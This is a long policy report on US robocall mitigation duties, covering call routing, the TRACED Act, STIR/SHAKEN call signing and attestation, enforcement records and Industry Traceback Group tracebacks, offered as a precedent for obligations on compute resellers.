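# Robocall mitigation duties as a precedent for holding providers responsible for customer conduct

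## Before 2020: how calls are routed and why carriers did not ask who was calling

Under US law, robocall mitigation duties require telephone companies to keep illegal automated calls off their networks. They are one example of what the law can require when a customer misuses a service, both of the company that sold the service and of that company's supplier, which may never have dealt with the customer.

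The question also arises for a compute reseller, a company that rents computing capacity from an owner and sells it on to its own customers. Someone who runs an AI system on resold capacity is the reseller's customer and is unknown to the company that owns the chips. Telephone calls have passed through similar chains of buyers and sellers for decades. Since 2019, Congress and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, have tried to make the companies in these chains partly responsible for the calls they carry. The record of those efforts can help show how similar duties would work for computing power.

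### The path of one call

A robocall is a call that someone makes with an autodialer (equipment that stores or generates telephone numbers and dials them) or that plays an artificial or prerecorded voice. Suppose a telemarketer robocalls a mobile phone in Ohio. The telemarketer buys service from an originating provider, which puts the call on the network. That provider has no direct connection to the phone, so it hands the call to an intermediate provider, which hands it to a second one. The second intermediate provider hands it to the terminating provider, the mobile company that serves the phone. "Upstream" means nearer to the caller, and "downstream" means nearer to the person called. If the call starts abroad, the first US company to receive it is the gateway provider. All of these companies, as well as resellers that own no network, are voice service providers, or providers for short.

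The telemarketer pays the originating provider, and each provider then pays the next one to carry the call onward. *Scam Robocalls* (Saunders and Frascella, 2022), a report for two consumer and privacy groups, explains that providers choose the next carrier by "least cost routing", which means each company generally looks for the cheapest onward path. Wholesale rates for calls to US mobile phones are below one cent a minute. A provider that charges 0.8 cents a minute and pays 0.7 to pass the call on earns a tenth of a cent a minute, and only if somebody answers.

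Providers further along a call's path know less about the caller. The originating provider has a contract with the telemarketer and a way to bill it, and can ask what the calls are for. The first intermediate provider has a contract with the originating provider but no dealings with the telemarketer, and the next knows only the intermediate provider that sent it the call. The terminating provider knows its own subscriber well and receives the complaints, but it is furthest from the source. By the time the call arrives there, it is also mixed with ordinary calls from many other companies, which makes bad traffic hard to pick out.

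Every provider can still see signs of illegal calling in its call detail records. It keeps these for billing, and they show each call's duration, the number it appeared to come from and the upstream company that sent it. Saunders and Frascella list the signs of an illegal campaign: few people answer, nearly all the calls last under a minute, and the displayed number changes almost every time. They cite a North Carolina lawsuit against a provider called Articul8, which according to the complaint sent more than 17 million calls through one downstream company in a single day. People answered 4.4 million of them, for an average of 11 seconds, and each displayed number was used for an average of only 1.08 calls. Short calls alone would prove little, since a recorded notice that a school is closed is short too. Using a new number for almost every call is much more suspicious, because an honest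 telemarketer usually keeps one number for a whole campaign to track responses.

### Cheap calls and cheap carriers

Fifty years ago a long-distance call within the United States cost 25 to 50 cents a minute and an international one a dollar or more, and companies rounded up to the next full minute. The FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) describes how prices then collapsed and providers competing for business began to bill in six-second steps. For someone who dials in bulk and loses most listeners within seconds, the billing step matters as much as the rate. At half a cent a minute, a million answered calls of 11 seconds each cost $5,000 if the company rounds each call up to a full minute, but $1,000 if it rounds up to 12 seconds. Scam-call victims who complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, in 2021 had lost a median of $1,200, which would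 pay for more than a million of these calls at the lower price.

Voice over internet protocol (VoIP), which carries calls over an internet connection, made it easier to become a carrier. A traditional telephone company needed lines and switches and had to clear regulatory hurdles. A VoIP provider can work with rented servers, online sign-ups and a virtual office. Many small VoIP firms are honest businesses, but Saunders and Frascella report that the ones carrying illegal robocalls are often one or two people working from home. In a January 2020 complaint, for example, the Department of Justice (2020) listed the principal place of business of a provider called TollFreeDeals as its owners' house in Paradise Valley, Arizona. According to the Social Security Administration's Office of the Inspector General (2020), the company allegedly carried 720 million calls in 23 days, more than 425 million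 of which lasted less than a second.

Sources disagree about whether every company in the chain profited from this traffic. Saunders and Frascella argue that robocalls continue because every company that handles an answered call earns something from it. The FCC, relying on an affidavit from the trade association USTelecom, reports that intermediate providers discourage very short calls because they tie up capacity and bring in little revenue. USTelecom represents established carriers and has an interest in saying this. Still, the two accounts are compatible. A tenth of a cent per call is too little to make the traffic worthwhile for a large network, but it is enough to support a two-person firm that specialises in "dialer traffic", the trade's name for bulk automated calls.

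The same technology made it easy to lie about who was calling. The number on the recipient's screen is data that travels with the call, and in internet calling the customer's own equipment can supply it. Displaying a false number is called spoofing. A fraudster can show the number of the Social Security Administration or a hospital, or one with the recipient's own area code, which people are more likely to answer. Companies downstream had no reliable way to check the number until providers began to sign calls digitally, as the TRACED Act of 2019 required. Callers can also evade blocking lists without spoofing, because some VoIP providers rent out numbers in blocks and a customer can use each number only once or twice.

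### Why carriers rarely blocked calls

A telephone company that was suspicious of some calls had reasons to carry them anyway, some of them legitimate. The Communications Act of 1934 treats telephone companies as common carriers, which must serve everyone on reasonable terms. The FCC long took that to mean that they should complete calls and generally not block them on their own judgment. Some carriers had also let calls to rural areas fail because these cost more to deliver, and the FCC had adopted rules against the practice.

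The FCC gradually expanded providers' permission to block calls. In 2017 it told them they could block calls that appeared to come from numbers not in use, and in June 2019 it went further with a ruling on blocking by default. The conditions were that the rural completion rules stayed in force and that callers could challenge blocks they thought inappropriate, according to the conference slides that include Frankel's *Laser Focus* (2019), a talk by the head of the telecom company ZipDX. According to the Department of Justice's *Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement and Deterrence Act 2020 Report to Congress* (2020), worry about liability for mistakenly blocking wanted calls kept some companies from blocking robustly until the FCC offered them legal protection in July 2020.

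Saunders and Frascella object that permission to block calls was never going to be enough, since a provider that blocks a call loses the payment for it. This argument is strong for upstream providers but weaker for terminating providers, because the calls annoy their own subscribers. Saunders and Frascella accept that terminating providers do try to block the calls.

One federal rule, the FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule, did cover companies that help illegal callers. Anyone who gives a telemarketer substantial assistance is liable if they know, or consciously avoid knowing, that the telemarketer is breaking the rule. The FTC first used this provision against a VoIP provider, Globex, in December 2019. Because liability depends on knowledge, carriers have little reason to investigate their customers. A carrier cannot ignore warnings, but before any arrive, it faces less legal risk if it has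 asked its customers nothing than if it has asked and received a troubling answer.

### Two laws aimed at callers

Many robocalls are legal. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) gives the examples of a school announcing a closure, a pharmacy saying a prescription is ready, and an airline reporting a delay. Calls from debt collectors, pollsters and charities can also be legal, even when the recipient doesn't want them. Illegal robocalls include frauds, such as a recording that poses as the tax authority and threatens arrest. They also include a real company's sales pitch for a real product, if the company never got the recipient's consent. Carriers have trouble identifying these sales calls because call records don't show whether the recipient consented.

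The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids autodialed or prerecorded calls to mobile phones unless the person called has agreed beforehand or there is an emergency. If the call contains advertising, the agreement must be in writing. The act also restricts calls to home landlines that use artificial or prerecorded voices, but is less strict about calls that sell nothing. It led to the National Do Not Call Registry, which opened in 2003 and lets people opt out of most sales calls, including those from live callers.

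The Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009, which President Obama signed in December 2010, prohibits spoofing (sending misleading caller ID information) "with the intent to defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of ...". The intent requirement protects a doctor who calls from a personal phone and displays the office number, or a domestic violence shelter that hides its number.

Both laws mainly target the person who makes the call, and both were in force while the problem grew. Americans received 5.2 billion robocalls, including legal ones, in March 2019, up 370 percent from December 2015, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2019).

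### Fines that nobody collected

To punish a robocaller, the FCC first proposes a fine, hears the caller's response and then issues a forfeiture order. Before the TRACED Act, it had to send a warning before proposing a fine under the 1991 law, and it had only one year to act on a violation. If the caller does not pay, the FCC cannot sue for the money itself and must refer the case to the Department of Justice, which decides whether to go to court.

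The government collected very little money from violators of the 1991 law. Fox News, carrying a Wall Street Journal story from March 2019, reported that the FCC had ordered violators to pay $208.4 million since 2015 and that the government had collected $6,790, or about one dollar in every 30,000. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FCC referred nine cases to the Justice Department between January 2018 and November 2023, and that the department actively pursued two.

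The nine-and-two figure is a little unfair to the Justice Department, because the FCC's list of referral dates shows that five of the nine cases arrived only in 2023, the last on November 21. The FCC caused some of the delay. It fined Kenneth Moser, a California telemarketer, in 2020 but did not refer the case until March 2023. The department's collection record is harder to excuse. According to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2023), it collected nothing in the referred cases in 2022 or in the first eleven months of 2023. Two of the fines on the FCC's referral list, $225 million against John Spiller and his associates and just under $300 million against a car-warranty operation called Sumco Panama, total about $525 million.

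Even a case that the government won took more than four years to reach judgment. In January 2020 the FCC proposed a fine against Scott Rhodes, a Montana man, for 4,959 spoofed calls. The Department of Justice later sued to recover the resulting $9.9 million penalty, and a court entered judgment in March 2024. The Congressional Research Service describes this money as recovered, but the FCC told Congress that neither it nor the Attorney General collected any such penalties in 2024, so the penalty had apparently not yet been paid.

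Callers were often beyond the reach of a lawsuit. Spoofing hides who is calling, so an investigator has to trace the call back through the providers one at a time. Some callers close their company when an investigation begins and open another. Spiller never paid, and Saunders and Frascella say he apparently continued in the same business under a different name. Many callers are also abroad, where American fines and court orders have little effect. About 90 percent of all robocalls appear to start inside the United States, but the Congressional Research Service quotes the FTC's view that a "significant proportion, if not the majority" of illegal ones start overseas.

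Eric Priezkalns, who runs the telecom trade site Commsrisk, draws a different lesson from the same record. In *3 Takeaways from the FCC Robocall Report to Congress*, he argues that the government gave up on punishing criminals and shifted the work to honest businesses, and that fraudsters with nothing to fear will always find a way round a block. His argument is strong for callers inside the country. Spiller and Rhodes were identifiable and had American addresses, and a Justice Department that gave robocalls higher priority could have moved against such people sooner. The argument is weaker for overseas call centres, which the department can reach only with the help of a foreign police force. But to reach American phones, those call centres need a gateway provider in the United States to accept their calls. The gateway provider has an American address, a contract with whoever sent the traffic,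 and a business that depends on other American companies continuing to take its calls.

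## 2019 to 2021: the TRACED Act and the signing of calls

In December 2019 Congress gave telephone companies duties of their own. The *Pallone-Thune Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement and Deterrence Act* (2019), known as the TRACED Act, passed the House by 417 votes to 3 and became law on December 30. The part that still dealt with callers dropped the required warning before a fine under the 1991 law, gave the FCC four years to act on an intentional violation, and let it increase the penalty by up to $10,000. The act left collection to the Justice Department, so it did little about unpaid fines.

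### What the act required of providers

Most of the new duties are in section 4. It ordered the FCC to make providers adopt STIR/SHAKEN within 18 months on the parts of their networks that use internet protocol (IP). STIR/SHAKEN is a set of standards for digitally signing a call's caller ID. STIR is a group of protocols from the Internet Engineering Task Force, and SHAKEN is American industry bodies' specification for implementing them. Carriers had set up the framework in 2018, so Congress was mandating a system the industry had already designed. On older equipment, providers only had to take "reasonable measures" towards an effective way of authenticating calls.

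Section 4 also bars providers from adding a separate charge for call authentication to the bills of consumers or small businesses. It required the FCC to write a safe harbour from liability for a provider that relies on signature data and accidentally blocks a wanted call or misjudges how far to trust one. A provider that received extra time to start signing had to run a "robocall mitigation program" in the meantime, to keep illegal robocalls from starting on its network. Under the act, this programme was a substitute for signing, but the FCC later required mitigation plans from providers that sign as well.

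Signing was the only duty for which Congress set a date. Congress was much less definite about vetting customers, and left the FCC to decide how much providers should have to know about them. Section 6 required the FCC to consider whether companies with access to telephone numbers should have to know who their customers are, and to write rules if it thought they would help. Section 12 concerns scammers who ring once and hang up, hoping that people will call back an expensive number. It required the FCC to consider making gateway providers check with the foreign originator what its calls were for before agreeing to carry them. Section 10 ordered a study of whether internet telephone companies should have to give the FCC their contact details and keep records good enough to trace a call. Section 13 required the FCC to register a single consortium to trace suspect calls, and allowed the FCC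 to publish the names of providers that refused to help.

### Deadlines and extensions

The FCC set the signing deadline at June 30, 2021, but gave many providers longer. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) describes these extensions. Providers with 100,000 or fewer subscriber lines at first had until June 30, 2023. In 2021 the FCC concluded that small providers without their own network facilities were a likely source of illegal robocalls, and shortened their extension by a year. The TollFreeDeals case suggests that the number of lines is a poor guide to how many calls a company sends, though it is a reasonable indication of what the company can afford.

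By December 2025 only two of the FCC's hardship extensions remained, and few companies used them. One covers providers that cannot obtain the credential they need to sign calls. The FCC found that 105 entries in its register of providers, 1.13 percent of the total, claimed this extension, and many did not fully explain the claim. Four entries claimed the other extension, which is for small companies whose customers call by satellite, a service too expensive for bulk calling.

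Two larger gaps have no end date. Congress required a delay for providers to the extent that they rely on non-IP equipment, until a way to authenticate calls on that equipment is developed and reasonably available. The FCC also exempts providers that do not control the network infrastructure needed to sign calls, which can include resellers. But it has also widened the signing duty, with orders covering gateway providers in 2022 and some other intermediate providers in 2023.

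### How a provider signs a call

Suppose the telemarketer from the earlier example displays an invented Ohio number, 614-555-0142, and calls 216-555-0187. On an IP network, the call begins with a SIP INVITE, a short request to the far end to set up the call. The INVITE carries both numbers, and the originating provider adds a token to it, the PASSporT. *PASSporT* (Wendt and Peterson, 2018) set out the token's basic format, and Wendt and Barnes (2019) added the two fields that SHAKEN needs, "attest" and "origid". For this call, the token might contain the following:

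| Field | What it holds | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| typ and ppt | The kind of token | "passport" and "shaken" |
| alg | The method of signing | ES256 |
| x5u | The web address of the signer's certificate | An address where anyone can download it |
| orig | The number that the call displays | 1 614 555 0142 |
| dest | The number called | 1 216 555 0187 |
| iat | The time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 | 1772460000 (9 a.m. in Ohio on March 2, 2026) |
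| attest | The provider's statement about the caller: A, B or C | A |
| origid | A code that the provider can use to find where the call entered its network | A string of 32 letters and digits |

The provider's computer runs these fields through a mathematical function to produce a fixed-length fingerprint, which changes completely if even one digit in the fields changes. It then combines the fingerprint with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should hold, to produce the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can use that key to make a new signature.

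The token and its signature travel with the call through the intermediate providers. When they arrive, the terminating provider does the following:

1. It reads the certificate's address from the token and fetches the certificate, a digital document that names the signer and contains its public key.
2. It checks that an approved authority issued the certificate and has not revoked it.
3. It uses the public key to check that the signature matches the contents of the token.
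4. It compares the two numbers in the token with the numbers in the call, and checks that the time is recent, so that nobody can reuse a token from another call.

If the telemarketer's call passes the check, the mobile company can show its subscriber that the number is verified, or use the result in its software for blocking calls or labeling them as spam. If an intermediate provider had changed 0142 to 0143 in the token, the check would fail. A call that arrives without a token can still go through.

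The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice proposing new rules, describes a provider as "encrypting" information into the PASSporT and the terminating provider as decrypting it. This wording is misleading because the token's fields are in a standard encoding that every company on the call's path can convert back to plain text. The signature prevents companies from altering the token unnoticed. The readable fields are useful because they let any downstream provider that receives the token see who signed the call.

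### What a signature proves

The documentation of 46 Labs' *Attestation Levels of Stir/Shaken calls*, from a telecom software company, defines the three levels:

- **A, full attestation.** The provider has authenticated the caller and knows that the caller may use the number. An ordinary subscriber of the originating provider would qualify.
- **B, partial attestation.** The provider has authenticated where the call started, but cannot verify the caller's right to the number. This can happen when a business runs its own switchboard and supplies the number itself.
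- **C, gateway attestation.** The provider knows which company handed it the call, but cannot authenticate the source. A call arriving from abroad is the usual case.

The checks at the receiving end don't test whether the attestation is true. If the originating provider marks a call A without ever having asked who the telemarketer is, the signature is still mathematically valid, and the mobile company usually has no way of finding out.

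Even a correctly assigned A does not show that a call is honest. If the provider knows the telemarketer and has rented it the number 614-555-0142, the call qualifies for an A, even if the recording on it threatens people with arrest. The National Consumer Law Center and two other groups told the FCC in a joint filing that calls at the highest level are not always safe, because callers can rent numbers temporarily (NCLC, 2026).

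A valid signature identifies the provider that vouched for the call, so an investigator can often go straight to that provider instead of tracing the call back one provider at a time. Signing is therefore more useful for holding providers accountable than for helping subscribers decide which calls to trust, and it works best when the signer deals directly with the caller.

### Who may sign

Industry bodies decide who receives a certificate. The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), which carriers organised in 2018 under a standards group called ATIS, sets the policies. It also selects the Policy Administrator, currently iconectiv, which vets providers and issues each approved one a credential called a service provider code token. The provider takes this token to a Certification Authority, which issues the certificate. There were 11 Certification Authorities in April 2026,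 according to the FCC. Certificates expire, so providers have to present their tokens again periodically.

The requirements for getting a signing certificate are light. A provider generally needs to have a current revenue form on file with the FCC, hold a company code, and appear in the Robocall Mitigation Database, the FCC's register of providers. Until May 2021 it needed direct access to telephone numbers from the national administrators, which kept some companies out. ZipDX told the FCC that a genuine voice provider can get the form and the code fairly easily. Light requirements make sense if the aim is for every provider to sign calls, but they also make a certificate weak evidence of good conduct.

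STI-GA (2026) reported that more than 1,900 providers were authorised to sign calls, and that over 550 had joined in the previous year. The smallest pay $450 a year and the largest $97,500. The FCC's register had 10,872 providers in April 2026, so fewer than one in five of them could sign in their own name. Some of the others may not have to, because they run older networks or are exempt.

The authority can also revoke a provider's credential, but so far it has done so mostly for unpaid fees and missing filings. In 2025 the Policy Administrator revoked 99 providers' credentials for unpaid fees and 99 for missing revenue data, and later reinstated 60 of them. Only seven providers faced revocation because the FCC had deleted their entries from the register. STI-GA explains that it moved cautiously because a company might let one entry lapse when an affiliate had another, and because some deleted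 companies quickly filed again. This caution is reasonable, since a provider that loses its credential can no longer sign calls for any of its customers, including honest ones. The lack of any reported revocations for improper attestation in 2025 is harder to explain, because the authority has defined the term and has a complaint form that covers it. A provider seems to have been much more likely to lose its credential for an unpaid fee than for a false A-level attestation.

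### Hiring another company to sign

Many small providers found it easier to pay another company to sign their calls. The FCC describes two such arrangements. In "hosted SHAKEN", a provider buys the service from a public or private cloud, and in "carrier SHAKEN", an intermediate provider signs the calls.

Both allowed the signature to identify the wrong company. Suppose a reseller signs up the Ohio telemarketer and sends the calls to a wholesale carrier, which signs them with its own certificate. The mobile company then sees the wholesale carrier's name, although that carrier has never dealt with the telemarketer. The reseller, which knows its customer, doesn't appear in the signature. The wholesale carrier also has little basis for choosing between A, B and C.

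In November 2024 the FCC adopted a rule against this. A provider with a duty to sign may still hire another company to do the technical work, but according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Effective Date for STIR/SHAKEN Rules* (2025), the provider must decide the attestation level itself and the calls must be signed with its own certificate. The rule also included record-keeping duties so that the agency could check these arrangements. It took effect on September 18, 2025, as the FCC (2025) announced in the Federal Register. Most of the 550 providers that joined in 2025 did so between June and September, which suggests that hundreds of companies had been sending calls under other firms' names or not signing at all.

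The rule covers only providers that have a duty to sign, so a reseller that is exempt because it controls no network infrastructure can still leave the signing to its supplier. In May 2026, the FCC proposed narrowing such exemptions.

### Signatures that never arrive

The TRACED Act requires the FCC to assess STIR/SHAKEN every three years. In the first assessment, in 2022, the agency found that STIR/SHAKEN was effective at authenticating caller ID but that some providers might be applying the standards inconsistently or incorrectly, according to TransNexus' *FCC sends STIR/SHAKEN report to U.S. Congress*. For the second, issued in December 2025, the agency asked whether it should also measure the effect on illegally spoofed calls, or on all illegal robocalls, according to *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025), from the law firm Mintz. Thirteen parties filed comments. The most common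 complaint, raised by eight of them, was that signatures disappear when a call crosses non-IP equipment, according to TransNexus' summary of the filings, *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*.

The older telephone network sets up calls with a different signalling system, which normally has no place for the token. If the Ohio telemarketer's provider signs the call but any later link on its path uses the older system, the token is lost and is not restored when the call returns to an IP network.

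TransNexus, which sells signing and robocall-prevention software, publishes monthly figures from the providers that use its products. In July 2025, only 38.2 percent of the calls those providers received still had their authentication data, after a decline that began in October 2024 (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2025*, 2025). The share rose to 44.4 percent in December 2025 (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*) and had reached a record 54.8 percent by August 2026 (*STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026*, 2026).

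The recent improvement may be partly an effect of the sample. TransNexus described its data as coming from "well over a hundred" providers in December 2025 and from "hundreds" in 2026, and 5.5 points of the rise came in July 2026 alone. More signers do not automatically mean that more calls arrive signed, since the number of authorised providers grew in 2025 while the share of signed calls fell.

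The largest carriers have few of these problems with each other. TNS, a company that sells call analytics, found that 85 percent of the traffic between seven large carriers, including AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile, was signed in 2025. Between smaller carriers the figure was 17.5 percent, according to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report* (2026). In the first half of 2026 the figures were about 85 and 20 percent (TNS, 2026). The large carriers had already reached 85 percent in 2023, so their share has barely risen in more than two years.

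TNS attributes the gap to the cost of modern equipment, which many small carriers have been slow to buy. Two trade groups, INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance, instead told the FCC that signing fails because carriers do not connect to each other over IP. They said the largest companies can exchange signatures, while smaller ones cannot offer their customers the same protection. A small carrier with a fully modern network may still lose signatures if a larger carrier will only exchange calls with it over an older, non-IP link.

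GSMA's *TNS 2024 Robocall Investigation Report* (2024) found that only 17 percent of calls from large carriers to smaller ones arrived with a signature in 2023. The large carriers were able to sign calls, since they signed most of the ones they sent each other. Most of the missing signatures were therefore probably lost in the connection or the receiving network, rather than left off by the large carriers. The figure doesn't show which side was responsible for the old link.

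TransNexus suspects that some providers may deliberately route calls over non-IP links to "launder" their identity from calls they have signed. That would let them meet the duty to sign while avoiding its consequences. However, TransNexus would gain from stricter signing rules, and ordinary least-cost routing would produce the same pattern wherever the cheapest path ran over older equipment.

Providers can fix this by replacing the old links or sending the token round them. In an "out-of-band" system, for example, a provider sends the token separately over the internet, and a company further along the path retrieves it and matches it to the call. According to the Cloud Communications Alliance's *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*, the FCC proposed in 2025 to give non-IP networks two years to upgrade or adopt a solution of this general kind. The TRACED Act allows the agency to require this once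 a workable method is reasonably available. Until then, a provider on old equipment can lawfully leave its calls unsigned if it runs a mitigation programme.

### Robocalls with an A

Five of the thirteen parties complained to the FCC about improper A-level attestations. One of them, USTelecom, said the problem was growing. T-Mobile reported seeing spoofed calls marked A. Providers have a commercial reason to give A-level attestations freely, because customers want their calls to get through and a B or C may make other companies more suspicious.

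According to the FCC's May 2026 notice, 89.4 percent of calls from the ten "most prolific generators of robocalls" carried an A-level attestation. The FCC took the figure from a filing by TransUnion, which sells caller identification services, and TransUnion took it from TransNexus.

The percentage shows less than it appears to. TransNexus ranks signers by the share of their signed calls that it identifies as robocalls, so a small company can outrank a large one that sends many more robocalls. The percentage covers all the calls that the ten companies signed, not just the robocalls. It also fell from 98.6 percent in TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026) to 71 percent a month later. Most importantly, many of the A attestations may be accurate. A robocaller is entitled to one if it rents its numbers from a provider that knows who it is, and some robocalls are legal.

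Two smaller figures from TNS are better evidence of false attestation. TNS found that 17 percent of confirmed spoofed calls carried an A in the first half of 2026. It also found an A on about 1.6 percent of calls displaying an invalid number, such as one that no carrier had assigned. Nobody can have the right to display an unassigned number, so a provider that marks such a call A either did not check the number or disregarded the problem. TNS has a reason to stress the weaknesses of signing because it sells products that work alongside it, but T-Mobile's account supports the same conclusion.

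A call's level is still some guide to whether it is a robocall. In TransNexus's August 2026 data, robocalls made up 1.6 percent of calls with an A, 3.8 percent of those with a B and 7.8 percent of those with a C, so a call with a C was about five times as likely to be a robocall as one with an A. But calls with an A are much more common, and weighting each rate by that level's share of traffic suggests that about two in five robocalls with a recorded level had an A. A company that blocked every C and trusted every A would stop many wanted calls from abroad and let through a large share of robocalls.

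Terminating providers can make better use of signature data by combining it with other signs. In its May 2026 notice, the FCC cites its second triennial report for the point that signatures supply information to the analytics software providers use to decide which calls to block or label. Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that such software often ignores the signature data. ZipDX proposed that terminating providers track each signer's record and judge a call partly by who signed it. A signer whose calls subscribers keep reporting would then lose credibility, whatever attestation level it claimed. This would work even against false attestations, as long as the signature isn't lost on the way, because a provider that lies about its customer still signs in its own name.

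## 2015 to 2026: tracing suspect calls back to their source

When a call arrives without a signature, or with one from a company that never dealt with the caller, an investigator must find the source by asking each provider in turn who passed it the call, a process the industry calls a traceback. A valid signature shortens the search, but the investigator still has to ask the signer who its customer was.

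### From a voluntary effort to an official one

To trace a suspect call, government investigators once needed a separate subpoena for every company in the chain, according to the FCC's 2025 report to Congress. A trace took months, according to *Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu*, a 2025 statement to a House subcommittee.

The Industry Traceback Group (ITG), run by Joshua Bercu, grew out of a working group that USTelecom formed in 2015 to simplify tracebacks, according to *What Is a Traceback?*, a page by the telecom software company ConnexCS. The group soon took in carriers from outside USTelecom and had 39 members by 2020. It completed about 20 tracebacks a month in 2018 and 800 in the first four months of 2020, according to the FCC's *Implementing Section 13(d) of the Pallone-Thune Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement* (2020). Cooperation was voluntary, and in November 2018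 the FCC wrote to eight providers to encourage it. Under a voluntary system, a company earning money from illegal calls has the most reason to ignore a traceback request, and a single refusal can end the trace.

The TRACED Act told the FCC to register a consortium, which must be neutral and competent, follow written practices, and concentrate on "fraudulent, abusive, or unlawful" traffic. The last condition comes from telecom privacy law, which protects customers' call records but lets carriers share them to stop abuse of the network. The ITG was the only applicant, and the FCC's Enforcement Bureau chose it on July 27, 2020.

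USTelecom's *For Providers* tells the companies it contacts that in December 2020 the FCC said all voice service providers were legally required to respond to the ITG. The rule took effect in May 2021 and at first required only a timely response. Since January 8, 2024, providers have had 24 hours to respond. The ITG is a private body funded by carriers and cannot fine anybody, but federal rules now require companies to answer it.

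### How a traceback works

A traceback starts with a single call. Suppose the Ohio telemarketer's recording goes to the voicemail of someone who uses YouMail, an app that lets people flag messages from robocallers. YouMail sends the ITG the call's details and a copy of the message. Other calls come from honeypots, decoy phone lines set up to attract robocalls, or from ITG members whose subscribers seem to be targets of fraud. A bank or utility can also ask for a trace when scammers use its name, and the ITG may charge a fee. Police and regulators supplied more than 800 of the 5,014 calls the group traced in 2024.

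ITG staff first decide whether the source is credible, whether the traffic looks fraudulent, abusive or unlawful, and whether the case is worth the effort. Then the trace goes as follows:

1. The ITG notifies the terminating provider, here the mobile company, through an online portal.
2. The mobile company finds the call in its records and enters the name of the intermediate provider that delivered it.
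3. That provider gets the same question and names the first intermediate provider, which in turn names the originating provider.
4. The originating provider identifies the telemarketer and reports whether it has warned the customer or cut it off.

Much of this process is automated. If all four companies in the example used their full 24 hours, the trace would take four days. Bercu told Congress that traces now take hours or days. In one case, the West Virginia State Police did not know which carrier to contact about an anonymous call threatening a rural high school. The ITG found the originating provider within hours, and the police learned that the call wasn't local, which helped them clear the school.

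Every provider needs staff who can answer traceback requests at short notice. *How To Respond to an ITG Traceback Request* (O'Daniel, 2026) describes the procedure at one company, Crexendo. The engineering, network operations, security and regulatory teams take part, and the company keeps all the evidence for at least five years.

An originating provider may reply that the call was legal because the recipient had agreed to it. According to *Government Affairs*, a page on the Cloud Communications Alliance's website, the ITG marks a trace "Strike Exempt" if it no longer has a reasonable basis to think the call was illegal. The ITG does not accept every claim of consent, since regulators reject consent that is buried in small print and covers thousands of companies. It was also working on a way for providers to challenge its description of a calling campaign.

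After completing a trace, the ITG may refer it to the FCC, the FTC, the Justice Department or a state attorney general. These agencies can use the ITG's findings as evidence against a provider. The ITG also holds a monthly call with them.

### When a provider does not answer

If the first intermediate provider ignores the request, the trace stops there, because nobody downstream knows where the call came from. Under the procedures the FCC reviewed in 2020, the ITG labels a provider non-cooperative only after repeated failures and a warning. The label has no legal effect of its own, but the ITG can pass the provider's name to enforcement agencies. The FCC must also publish a yearly list of providers that refused to take part, with any reasons they gave. It can remove a provider from the Robocall Mitigation Database for ignoring requests, which cuts the provider off from other American networks.

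Some providers worried that their contracts forbade them to name customers. In 2020, the Cloud Communications Alliance asked the FCC to let such providers wait for a subpoena. The FCC replied that it was reasonable to call a provider non-cooperative if it refused to identify the source of unlawful traffic. It later added that contracts that delay or prevent cooperation go against the purpose of the TRACED Act.

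A company can also answer on time but say it cannot find the call. Industry Traceback Group (2025), a letter to the FCC about the previous year's work, reports that this reply has become more common. The reply is hard to deal with because it may be true, for instance if the downstream company named the wrong upstream provider. The ITG has responded by holding the downstream company responsible. If the first intermediate provider in the example denies having seen the call, the trace counts against the second, which says it received the call from the first. This may be harsh on an honest carrier with a dishonest wholesale customer. But that carrier is the only downstream company that had a contract with the customer, and it should have billing records to prove its account.

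### What the figures show

The same letter gives the following figures. The "all time" column runs from the launch of the ITG's portal to the end of 2024.

| | 2023 | 2024 | All time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracebacks of suspected illegal robocalls | 3,737 | 3,606 | 17,030 |
| Tracebacks of live scam calls | 607 | 1,408 | Not given |
| Providers identified | 699 | 714 | 2,158 |
| Non-responsive providers | 94 | 77 | 459 |
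| Completed tracebacks in which the provider warned or cut off the caller | 84% | 69% | 73% (since late 2021) |
| Average hops per traceback | 5.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Subpoenas and similar demands received | 198 | 330 | 802 |

The number of non-responsive providers fell in the first year of the 24-hour rule, which is encouraging, but the ITG counts a provider as non-responsive only if it left three or more requests unanswered in the period. The 77 therefore exclude a firm that ignored two requests and then closed, as well as one that always replies that it cannot find the call.

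The drop from 84 to 69 percent is more worrying, and the ITG gave no reason for it. In about 7 percent of completed tracebacks in 2024, providers said their customer had been hacked. Even if none of those customers got a warning, and there were no such cases in 2023, that would explain less than half of the drop. The percentage also counts providers that email the customer a warning and keep carrying the calls the same as those that close the account.

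Fewer hops mean fewer companies to ask, but the drop may mostly reflect which calls the ITG chose to trace. In 2024 it traced 800 calls to suspected SIM boxes, which are devices that place calls through ordinary mobile accounts. Those calls probably have short paths. If they passed through two companies each and the rest averaged 5.5, the overall average would be 4.9.

The ITG describes its tracebacks as a sample that represents millions or billions of calls. The selection depends on what YouMail's users flag, which decoy lines ring, and what the police are working on, so the sample is not random. The 131 fewer robocall traces in 2024 therefore do not show whether illegal robocalls fell that year, when the ITG was putting more effort into live scams. The number of traces leading to a provider is also a poor guide to how bad it is, since a mobile network with tens of millions of customers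 will turn up more often than a two-person firm. Least-cost routing can also send calls from the same campaign through different carriers, so one trace may miss some of the companies involved.

Tracebacks are much better evidence about individual providers. A completed trace identifies the companies that carried a particular call, and if a small provider repeatedly appears in traces of similar scams, it either knows about the calls or isn't checking.

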